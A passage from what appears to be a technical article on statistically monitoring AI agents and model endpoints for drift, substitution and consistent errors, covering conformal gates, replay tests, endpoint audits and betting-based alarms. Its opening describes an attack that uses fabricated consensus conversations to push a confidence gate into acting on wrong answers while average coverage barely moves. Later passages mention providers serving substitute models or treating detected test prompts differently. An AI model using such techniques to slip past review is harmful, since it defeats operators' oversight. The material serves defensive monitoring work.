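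Hu and Su attacked a version of this gate built from four open models and their token probabilities. They calibrated the models while each answered alone, then showed them a fabricated conversation in which the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 76%. An attacker who didn't know the right answers could target the 10% of questions on which the models were least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so an operator monitoring the average would see little change.

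When the fake conversation turned a right answer into a wrong one, the gate acted on the wrong answer without review in 12% of cases. For the larger model Qwen2.5-32B on its own, the figure was 71%. Calibrating on conversations with the same kind of pressure restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted without review on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack. An operator would also have to anticipate the attack to collect the calibration examples.

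## Testing whether an agent has changed since a reference was recorded

A gate's guarantee lasts only as long as the agent stays the same, so the shop needs a way to notice when it changes. The cheapest alarm looks at one new message at a time. Suppose the shop has agreement scores for 99 ordinary messages, each from ten runs, and a new message comes in on which the runs split six to four. Three of the 99 reference scores are 0.6 or lower. The conformal p-value of the new message is

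p = (1 + number of reference scores at or below the new one) / (n + 1),

which is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. If the shop raises an alarm whenever p is at most 0.05, this message triggers one.

The ranking argument used for the gate also limits false alarms here. If the agent hasn't changed and the message is ordinary, all 100 scores are exchangeable, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank. For p to be 0.05 or less, the new score must be among the five lowest, which happens at most 5% of the time. Ties make alarms rarer. If six more reference messages scored 0.7, a new score of 0.7 would give p = 0.10, so only scores of 0.6 or less would trigger the alarm. With fewer than 19 reference messages, p is always above 0.05, so the alarm cannot go off.

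Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the 5% false-alarm rate, like the gate's coverage, is only an average over reference sets. Without ties, a shop with 99 reference messages has a 44% chance of a false-alarm rate above 5% and a 5% chance of one above 9%.

An unlucky reference set also pushes every p-value in the same direction, so the p-values are not independent. This is a problem when the shop pools them, because Fisher's combination test, a standard way to do so, adds up their logarithms and assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new tasks as reference tasks, and large numbers of both, the test's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of 5%.

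They also prove that another standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, still works. It limits the average share of false alarms among the messages it flags. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* covers the same use. But the procedure needs a large reference. With 99 reference scores, no p-value can be lower than 0.01, so with 300 new messages and a 5% limit, it flags either at least 60 of them or none.

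The alarm can still miss a change. If an update makes the agent repeat the same wrong action in all ten runs, the score is 1.0, every reference score is at or below it, and so p is 1. The alarm would also miss the 90/10 reversal, because the score stays at 0.9.

The alarm also cannot distinguish an odd message from a changed agent. An unchanged agent's runs might split six to four on a message about three lost parcels, and a changed agent's runs might split the same way on a plain refund request. Both cases score 0.6, so no threshold on the score can tell them apart. To test whether the agent has changed, the shop has to keep the message fixed.

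### Replaying stored messages

Suppose 18 of 20 stored runs on the broken-kettle message ended in a refund, but only 10 of 20 new runs did. Fisher's exact test (which is separate from the combination test) gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If nothing has changed, the 40 runs are exchangeable, and the 28 refunds could have fallen in either group. If we deal the 40 runs at random into two groups of 20, the first group gets 18 or more refunds 0.7% of the time and 10 or fewer another 0.7%. The p-value is the sum, about 0.014.

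With ten runs on each side and the same rates, nine refunds against five, p is 0.14, so a shop that replays too few runs will often miss a large change. The reversal is much easier to detect. If refunds fall from 18 in 20 to 2 in 20, p is below one in a million.

A shop with fifty stored messages could run this test on each one, but at a 5% level it should expect up to two or three false alarms when nothing has changed. Dividing the 5% by fifty corrects for this, but it lowers the p-value threshold for each message to 0.001, and the kettle message's fall from 18 refunds to 10 would no longer be significant. A permutation test instead combines all the messages into one test.

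1. For each message, measure the distance between the stored runs and the new ones, and add up the distances.
2. Within each message, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the runs and compute the sum again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Divide one plus the number of shuffles with a sum at least as large as the real one by 1,000.

The result has the same form as the conformal p-value, for the same reason. If nothing has changed, the real labelling is one of 1,000 equally likely ones. Small shifts on many messages add up, even if they go in opposite directions, because step 1 compares each message only with itself. But the test can miss a large change on one rare kind of message if the other 49 are unchanged, so it's worth looking at each message's distance separately too.

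### Measuring distance when the output is text

For final actions, the distance can be a simple comparison of frequencies. Free text needs more thought, since two long replies almost never match word for word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = (average similarity of two old outputs) + (average similarity of two new outputs) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new output).

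In the kettle example, we can give two runs a similarity of 1 if they end in the same action and 0 otherwise. Two old runs then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new runs match with probability 0.5, and an old and a new run match with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.82 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be 0 if the two versions behaved identically.

For text, Gao and colleagues counted the positions where two outputs had the same token. They drew an average of ten continuations for each of 25 Wikipedia snippets. The test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that a provider had watermarked or quantized (stored with fewer bits per weight to save money). In summer 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) for four of Meta's Llama models. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The reference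 can also be earlier outputs from the same endpoint, so the shop could use this test without having any weights.

A detected difference may not matter to the shop. On the Wikipedia prompts, the test detected a change in a Llama model more than half the time after just one pass of extra training on code. Among the commercial endpoints, distance was only moderately related to differences in coding accuracy (R² = 0.39).

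Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system called Stability Monitor, which uses the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average gap between an old and a new output) − (average gap between two old outputs) − (average gap between two new outputs).

If two different actions have a gap of 1, the kettle example again gives 2 × 0.5 − 0.18 − 0.5 = 0.32. The system handles text differently, turning the first token of each reply into an embedding so that replies that open with similar words count as close. Each "fingerprint" uses 800 short requests on a fixed set of prompts, and a permutation test compares it with the stored one.

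Leshin and colleagues tested the system by running models on their own server, taking a fingerprint every hour, and then changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 1 |
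| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The small temperature change took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect. There were no false alarms, but each experiment had only a few fingerprints before the change, all from a server the experimenters controlled. This is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate on a busy commercial service. The first token also captures little of an agent's behavior, since a reply that begins "I've checked your order" could end in either a refund or an escalation.

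Choosing prompts carefully can greatly reduce the number of requests a test needs. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model outputs the same first token every time if that token is clearly the most likely, but when two are almost equally likely, a tiny change to the weights can change which one it outputs. Checking five such prompts every hour would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 at distinguishing changed models from unchanged ones, compared with 0.61 for Gao and colleagues' test at a similar cost.

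Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. In one of them, Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another, which the provider's public changelog confirms. The method requires setting the temperature and seeing the first token, which not every service allows. But a shop can still use the idea by including some stored messages on which the agent's runs already disagree.

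### Comparing an endpoint with a local copy

A provider that recognises test prompts could answer them with the genuine model and everything else with a cheaper one. To avoid this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses ordinary questions from real ChatGPT users and asks each one only once.

The tester needs a local copy of the model that the provider claims to serve. For each question, the tester gets one response from the provider and 100 from the local copy. The tester scores each response by finding each token's rank in the local model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of those ranks. The tester then finds where the provider's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so over 100 questions the positions should spread evenly. The Cramér–von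 Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model from zero to all of them, and averaged the test's power over that range. Against 4-bit versions of three models, the average was 0.39 for Gemma, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.64 for Llama. A test using maximum mean discrepancy, with the same number of requests, averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63. Hidden system prompts that encourage a model to ignore its safety rules were easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. But for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral the average was only 0.05, about what false alarms alone would produce.

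The test requires a local copy of the model, so it can't be used on closed models such as Claude and GPT. It checks whether the provider serves the model it advertises, which is slightly different from what the shop wants to know. A provider that served the wrong model last month and the right one today would pass, even though the model had changed.

### When honest variation sets off the alarm

A very sensitive test also detects differences that nobody minds. One of the services that Zhu and colleagues checked left out the space at the start of each Mistral response. The maximum mean discrepancy compares text position by position, so the missing space shifted every later character by one, and the test raised an alarm every time. When they put the space back, the alarm rate fell to 21%.

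Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *AgentProv*. They kept the weights of five small models fixed and added a system prompt that was either a single space, a short sentence or about fifty tokens of customer-service instructions. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, and Zhu and colleagues' test did so in 8. Adding just the single space caused Gao and colleagues' test to make this error for three of the five models.

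Whether such an alarm is false depends on what the tester wants to know. A new system prompt doesn't matter if the tester only wants to know which model the provider runs. But for a shop that rents a complete agent, a new prompt may break the handling of refunds, just as the word limit made Claude Code worse. The shop therefore has to decide which variations it accepts before it can set a threshold.

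Gao and colleagues accepted two versions of the model, one with 32-bit weights and one with 16-bit weights, and raised an alarm only if the endpoint differed from both. This keeps the false-alarm rate within its limit, because an endpoint serving either version will rarely fail the comparison with that version.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to between 16 and 19 honest settings for each of its four main experiments. The settings include different temperatures, limits on which tokens the model may draw, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt and several levels of precision. The method builds on the observation that a setting shifts all of an endpoint's responses together, whereas a provider who sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few responses that stand out.

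For each response, the auditor computes how improbable the tokens are under a local copy of the claimed model and subtracts the value expected for that model's own output. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives a score z. The auditor then chooses the single temperature that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift they share, and counts the responses with z above 3.

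To set the threshold, the auditor simulates honest audits under every setting in the pool, finds the count of odd responses that each setting exceeds at most 5% of the time, and uses the largest of these counts. In one experiment, the threshold was seven odd responses out of 200. A 10% substitution replaces about 20 of the 200 responses, so roughly a third or more of those 20 have to be odd for the audit to detect it.

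Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 honest endpoints from independent providers, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The power figures below are for 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute.

| Model and length of responses | Highest false-alarm rate at any endpoint | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, up to 30 tokens | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, up to 400 tokens | 0.002 | 0.69 |
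| Gemma, up to 30 tokens | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, up to 400 tokens | 0.069 | 1.00 |

The two earlier tests had a power of 0.00 once Mei and colleagues calibrated them to the same range of honest settings, because a threshold high enough to pass every honest setting was too high to detect a 10% substitution. This comparison covered only the short responses. The power figures for API-TAIL may be somewhat inflated, because the genuine nine tenths of each mixture came from a local copy of the model under its standard settings, not from a live service.

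The test almost never detected one substitute, the previous release of the Qwen model served from the developer's own platform. The detection rate was 0.00 on long responses at 10% substitution, and never more than 0.07 even at 25% substitution or with 400 requests, though the 0.69 in the table is for the same release from another provider. The way the developer's platform serves the model probably makes its responses look more typical, but the paper doesn't establish the cause.

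The calibration protects honest providers from false alarms only if their settings resemble something in the pool of honest settings. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of the pool, the false-alarm rate at the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% on short responses. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, even though the pool included a default system prompt.

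API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, so a shop that rents a closed model can't use it, but the shop can measure normal variation from its own records. Suppose it stores one reference, then replays its messages on 19 days when it has no reason to suspect a change, and records each day's distance from the reference. If today's distance is larger than all 19, the conformal p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. This test treats each day as one item, so ordinary differences between days no longer count as evidence of a change. It assumes that the agent hadn't changed on any of the 19 days, and repeating it every day requires a further correction.

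For some services that range will be wide. In November 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change almost every time it fingerprinted Kimi-K2 on DeepInfra, but none at the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer. Other alarms have a definite cause that customers may never notice. An alarm went off for the provider Parasail a month later, and the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

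### From model endpoints to agents with tools

The replay and the permutation test are easy to apply to agents, because they need only a count of answer classes for each message. Tool sequences are probably easier to compare than arguments, because the more an unchanged agent varies, the more runs it takes to detect a change. In Yagubyan's office tasks, repeated runs by the same agent had an average similarity of 0.87 in the order of their tool calls but only 0.69 in the arguments.

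AgentProv comes closest to a tested version of this check for agents. It gives a model 20 tasks, such as sending an email, each with several equally suitable tools. It runs each task 50 times, records which tool the model picks, and uses a permutation test to compare the choices with a reference. For a closed model, the reference can come from the developer's official service, so the tester doesn't need the model's weights.

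With 50 attempts per task, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models and raised no false alarms when it compared a model with itself. It distinguished 94% of the pairs with ten attempts per task and 66% with five. However, these were all different models, and an update to a single model may change its choices much less.

Tool choices were also more stable than text under the added system prompts. AgentProv gave one false alarm in 15, for a small Gemma model whose tool calls changed format under the customer-service prompt. AgentProv is much weaker than API-TAIL at detecting partial substitution. It missed the change when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o in half the requests, and when GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4 in 60% of them. Its distance measure sums squared differences, so replacing half the requests produces only about a quarter of the signal that replacing all of them would.

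AgentProv tests only a single choice of tool, though, and it tests the model without the software around it. The Claude Code problems in spring 2026 did not affect the API, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. One of the three faults was a decision to lower the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium". A test that queried the model directly, with its own settings, would not have detected these faults.

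Anthropic's postmortem adds that each fault affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, and that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's internal checks missed all three faults because employees used different builds from customers, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

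A shop can easily avoid the first two by replaying messages through the same version that its customers use and including conversations that someone resumes after a long break. Small drops take many runs to detect. To notice a fall in the refund rate from 90% to 87% four times out of five, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop would need about 1,800 independent runs of each version.

Evidence on complete runs is scarce. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that stores an agent's past runs, so that only the new version has to be run, and compares the two versions on features such as the number of steps and the tools used. The paper reports that this comparison had 86% power where a test of pass rates had none. But the pass rate was 100% throughout, and the experiment didn't introduce a known change, so the 86% could just as well be a rate of false alarms. Experiments with deliberate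 faults were still in preparation, and Bhardwaj did not test agents that take hundreds of steps.

A convincing experiment would replay a few hundred complete tasks before and after removing one rule from an agent's returns policy, and count the alarms. It would also replay the tasks several times with only the day and the server load changed.

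## Monitoring over time with a limited false-alarm rate

A shop that replays its stored messages every day can't keep its overall false-alarm rate at 5% by repeating the same 5% test. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Tests that share one stored reference aren't independent, so the actual chance will differ, but it will usually be far above 5%.

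Dividing the 5% by 30, like the earlier correction for fifty messages, covers only the first 30 days, because those checks use up the full 5%. The shop needs a test whose result it can check after every run for as long as it likes.

### Betting against normal behaviour

Testing by betting, the idea behind Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's stopping rule, limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each run, bets that the agent will depart from its expected behaviour. The odds are set so that no bet gains on average while the agent behaves as expected. The test raises an alarm if the wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen limit on the false-alarm rate. For a limit of 5%, the threshold is 20.

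The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, published in 1939. If the wealth W can't become negative and no bet gains on average, then

P(W reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose many gamblers play this game and each stops on reaching 20. Their average wealth can't exceed the 1 they started with, so at most one in 20 can reach 20.

In the kettle example, the agent should depart from the usual refund in at most 10% of runs. The shop multiplies the wealth by 3.7 after a departure and by 0.7 after a refund. At a departure rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3.7 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 1, and at any lower rate it is below 1. The runs can depend on each other, as long as the chance of a departure on the next run is at most 10% whatever happened before.

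With these factors, the alarm sounds if three of the first five runs depart, or four of the first ten, or five of the first fourteen. If the agent departs exactly 10% of the time, the alarm has about a 3% chance of ever sounding. This is lower than 5% because the wealth is usually above 20, rather than exactly 20, when the alarm sounds.

If departures rise to 40%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.4 ln 3.7 + 0.6 ln 0.7, or about 0.31, per run. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the alarm should sound after roughly ten runs, though the exact average is nearer 11, again because of the jump. The 90/10 reversal, which self-agreement did not detect, sets off this alarm after three runs 73% of the time.

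The bet is suited to detecting a large change. If departures rise only to 20%, the wealth tends to shrink slightly, and the alarm may never sound. Factors of 2 and 8/9 would be best for detecting that smaller change, but detection would still take about 67 runs.

The 10% limit also needs to be right. If the shop took it from a reference with two departures in 20 runs, the true rate could easily be 15%, and an unchanged agent would then set off the alarm about one time in six. The shop could instead use the 95% upper confidence bound as the limit, which is 28% for two departures in 20, but even the best bet would then need about 90 runs to detect a rise to 40%. With 20 departures in 200 stored runs, the upper bound is 14% and the best bet needs about 15 runs to detect the same rise, so a larger reference soon saves more runs than it takes to collect.

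### When the change comes late

While the agent behaves normally, the gambler gradually loses money. At a departure rate of 10%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.19 per run, so after 100 runs the wealth is typically a few billionths of its starting value. If departures then rise to 40%, the gambler must first win back these losses, so the alarm takes about 71 runs instead of ten.

Change-point methods deal with this by restarting the bet. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) generalize two classical procedures, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. CUSUM resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Shiryaev–Roberts adds a new gambler with a wealth of 1 before every run and tracks the gamblers' total wealth.

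Restarting weakens the guarantee, because each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, and one will almost certainly happen eventually. With an alarm threshold of 1/α, Shin and colleagues guarantee only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α runs. A threshold of 20 therefore guarantees an average of only 20 runs before a false alarm, so a team that does one run a day might prefer a threshold of 1,000.

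*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the stronger guarantee by splitting the initial wealth of 1 among gamblers who start at different times. Each gambler bets nothing until its turn, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. One simple split gives the gambler who starts at run t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), since these shares add up to 1. The table shows roughly how many runs each method then needs to detect a rise from 10% to 40%.

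| Normal runs before the change | Single bet, alarm at 20 | Reset to 1, alarm at 1,000 | Shared wealth, alarm at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| 100 | 71 | 22 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 624 | 22 | 54 |

The first and last methods have at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, while the middle one guarantees an average of at least 1,000 runs between false alarms. Liu and colleagues divide the wealth more efficiently and prove that any method that limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm must take longer to detect later changes, by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

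They tested their detector on synthetic data and on photographs with added distortions, but not on language-model agents. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier betting methods.

### Learning what to bet on

The kettle bet requires the shop to know which action to watch and how much its frequency might change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) uses a small neural network to learn both. It appears to describe the first formal betting test for changes in a language model's behaviour.

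The test sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A scoring function rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. The network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, turns the two scores into a bet, and the wealth is multiplied by

(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε.

Here ε is the largest difference in behaviour that the test tolerates, measured as the largest average gap between the two φ terms that any network of the chosen type could produce. If ε = 0 and the two models behave identically, the φ terms cancel on average, so the average factor is 1 whatever the network has learned. If ε is positive and the behaviours differ by no more than ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so Ville's inequality still applies.

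Richter and colleagues trained three models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, on unsafe replies to make ten altered checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts per test, they detected the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and they needed fewer prompts to detect the more distant ones. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models, but with only 24 repetitions per model, that means at most one false alarm each, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. The mathematics is therefore better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment is.

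To choose a tolerance, they measured how far Llama's toxicity scores moved when only its sampling settings changed. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of Llama that they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. The version furthest from the original had learned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

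For the shop's agent, the score could be 1 if the action matches the usual one for that message and 0 otherwise. This would detect a swap between kettles and parcels, which a score based only on "refund or not" could miss. A harder problem is that the test needs fresh responses from the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn. The shop can store responses in advance, but each can be used for only one bet, because the network then trains on it. A store of 2,000 responses is therefore enough to test 2,000 new ones.

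Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, avoid using up the reference data by comparing each new item with the average over a fixed calibration set. The betting strategy may not use this set to choose its bets. The guarantee is weaker because it controls only the average time to a false alarm, and only approximately, with an error that vanishes as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, 30 calibration items were enough.

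The evidence comes from three real streams of text or images, including data from a clinical AI scribe (software that drafts medical notes). Bettors that kept updating their estimate of what had changed detected shifts faster than fixed measures did. Some used a language model to describe the possible change in words, which would also help the shop start looking for the cause. But because this method monitors live traffic, an alarm may reflect a change in the customers rather than in the agent.

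### Tests of new versions, forecasts and simulations

Other work on tracking agents offers different guarantees, or none. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay checks each new version of an agent with Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the test must decide whether the agent still passes 90% of its runs or has fallen to 80%. Wald's test is also a bet, and its wealth doubles after a failed run and is multiplied by 8/9 after a pass. The version fails if the wealth reaches 18 and passes if it drops to about 0.1. If the runs are independent, these thresholds limit the chance of failing a good version to about 5% and the chance of passing a bad one to about 10%.

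Bhardwaj's formula gives an average of about 54 runs whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test. (The paper's example gives 34 runs for the 80% case, which doesn't follow from the formula.) In experiments with real calls to models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test took 22 runs instead of 100, or 78% fewer. That result reflects an agent that never failed, because an unbroken series of passes always reaches the lower limit at the same point, and the reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes fails.

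The guarantee covers one decision about one version. A team that tests 30 good versions, each at a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, the same as the shop with its daily tests. Bhardwaj leaves continuous monitoring to future work.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) continuously monitor 50 agents in the ICML workshop paper *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*. They score each agent hourly, based on benchmarks, downloads, online comments and developer activity, and forecast later scores with intervals meant to contain them 80% of the time. When a score falls outside its interval, the next interval becomes wider, and when it falls inside, the next becomes slightly narrower. This method, called adaptive conformal inference, brings the long-run share of scores inside their intervals to the 80% target even when conditions change,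 provided the changes are bounded.

The hourly scores are real data, but the paper's error bounds for chains of agents are based on simulation. After a new release of the coding agent Windsurf, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours, then settled over the next two days. Coverage averaged 80.4% across agents but was below 75% for five volatile ones.

These intervals would make a poor alarm. Even when nothing has happened, a score should fall outside an 80% interval one time in five, and the method restores that rate after every change. This keeps the forecasts calibrated but doesn't limit false alarms. The scores also reflect an agent's public reputation and benchmark results, so a shop's own agent could start refusing refunds without affecting them.

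*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are widespread. Its method reports a change when the test statistic is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. This rule of thumb is cautious but has no stated false-alarm rate. The method also needs token probabilities, so it requires more than black-box access.

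In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reports that agents' task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6% over long use. These results come from 847 simulated workflows, so they show what could happen under the simulation's assumptions and are not evidence about deployed agents. Rath combines 12 measures into a stability index and raises an alarm when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row, but does not calculate how often a stable agent would trigger the alarm.

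Part of the result is also circular. Rath used the index to sort the workflows into stable and drifting, then found that the drifting ones needed about three times as many human interventions. But the rate of human intervention is one of the 12 measures in the index.

### After an alarm

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspending a feature. The shop's first step is to send refund decisions to employees, because the gate's guarantee may no longer hold. Xie likewise suggests suspending old calibration guarantees until someone has rebuilt them.

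The investigation can start by estimating when the change happened. If the shop restarts its bets, the one that has won the most since it began indicates the date. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) uses this method and proves that the error in the estimated date shrinks as the number of items per round grows. The shop can then look for a new model version, prompt or returns policy around that date, and replay the stored messages to see which ones now end differently.

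*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses another betting test to decide whether the change is for the better. Each item scores 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old one is right, and 0 otherwise. People label one item at a time until the bets show that accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance. The chance of a wrong verdict is at most α no matter when the labelling stops.

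Items on which both versions give the same answer need no label. A language-model judge estimates the labels for the rest in advance and helps choose which ones people should check. In tests of model updates on MMLU-Pro, this method needed fewer labels than the alternatives the paper tested.

If the alarm was false, the shop can keep its reference and restart the wealth at 1, although each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. If the change was real and harmful, the shop should try to reverse it. If the change was real and acceptable, the shop records a new reference, has people check it, and recalibrates the gate. It should use fresh runs for this, since the runs that set off an alarm tend to contain more departures than the agent normally makes.

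### How re-recording can hide gradual change

Suppose the shop records a new reference every month, while the agent's departure rate on the kettle message rises by two percentage points a month. Even the best bet would need about 1,400 runs to detect a rise from 10% to 12%, so the first month will probably pass without an alarm. The reference rate then becomes 12%, and 14% the month after. After 15 months the agent departs in 40% of runs, yet no monthly comparison has shown more than a small change. A bet against the original 10% limit, started in month ten when the rate was 30%, would have raised an alarm after about 21 runs.

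The same thing can happen without anyone deciding to re-record. Liu and colleagues point out that some betting methods rank each new score among all the scores so far. After a change, the new scores gradually fill the comparison pool and begin to look typical. Their method uses a fixed reference to avoid this.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five GPT-4o mini agents that exchanged answers to questions. One agent eventually began to give a useless reply up to 75% of the time. When this change took 10 steps, an alarm with limits based on the previous 200 steps detected it. When it took 800 steps, the limits shifted along with the behaviour and the alarm mostly failed to detect the change, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

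A fixed reference had the opposite problem. Some correct answers changed during the simulation, and the alarm kept sounding because the agents were learning the new ones. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. This is plausible for monitors that use only behaviour, since a useful change and a harmful one can look the same until someone checks them against the returns policy.

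The shop can keep the original reference and run two alarms, one against it and one against the latest approved version. The alarm against the original will sound after enough approved changes, and someone should then review their combined effect, even if each change seemed reasonable. Two alarms with 5% false-alarm rates could have a combined rate of up to 10%, so the shop should raise both thresholds from 20 to 40 to keep the combined rate within 5%.

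## When agents repeat the same error

Comparing today's agent with a reference can reveal a new error, but the shop's gate still uses self-agreement to decide which refunds go out. The gate fails when the agent makes the same mistake in most or all of its runs, which is called a consistent error.

Suppose the kettle came from a clearance sale, for which the returns policy requires escalation. The agent overlooks this and issues a refund in 60% of runs, and escalates correctly in the other 40%. If the shop acts on a majority vote instead of a single run, its error rate rises from 60% to 68% with five runs and 85% with 25, because adding runs makes the agent's more common answer, here the wrong one, more likely to win.

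More runs make it more certain which answer is most common, but they lower the average agreement score. It is 0.70 with five runs and 0.62 with 25, and it approaches 0.6 as the number of runs grows. A gate that requires five matching runs would pass an action for this message only 9% of the time, but 88% of the actions it passed would be wrong refunds.

If the agent makes the mistake in 95% of runs, all ten runs end in the wrong refund 60% of the time. In those cases, the error passes even the strictest agreement threshold.

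### How often agreeing runs are wrong

In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its runs were consistent. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, studied single tool calls, where agents vary even less. They gave five models requests that each needed one call with the right arguments, and sampled every call five times at a temperature of 0.8. In one closed frontier family, 94% to 96% of the resampled calls were identical. Agreement predicted whether a call was correct with an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for the two models in that family, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for two open-weight models whose calls varied more.

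When almost every call gets a perfect agreement score, most pairs of a wrong call and a right call are tied, and the AUROC counts each tie as half. For example, if 20% of the wrong calls and 2% of the right ones varied between samples, the AUROC would be 0.59. Across the five models, the more often a model's samples were unanimous, the less well agreement separated wrong calls from right ones (a correlation of −0.96).

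Zhao and colleagues withhold the models' names, so an operator can't tell whether the result applies to their own model. A whole task also leaves more room for variation than a single model call does. In Mehta's multi-step experiment, three runs of Claude gave the same answer on only 62% of questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement as a measure of confidence on 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected the answers, 50 each time they put a question to a model. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. Agreement was positively correlated with the most common answer being right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only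 0.20 to 0.59.

The largest model's answers were the most consistent across runs but no more accurate. In 77% of GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched, and the matching answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 62% and 36%. Some of the GPQA answer keys may be wrong, which would inflate both error rates. The participants didn't log the model versions, but a small rerun with logged versions also found higher agreement without higher accuracy.

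*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest results. It tested whether agreement across ten samples could separate 500 wrong factual answers from 500 right ones when the model had assigned every answer a probability of at least 0.95. The AUROC was close to chance, at 0.516 for Qwen3-8B and 0.535 for Mistral-7B. Both are small open models, and restricting the test to high-probability answers leaves little variation to measure. The 500 errors also appear to be ones that had already recurred across samples, which would push the AUROC further towards 0.5. The result is therefore good evidence of how agreement performs on consistent errors, but not of how it performs overall.

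### Why wrong runs agree

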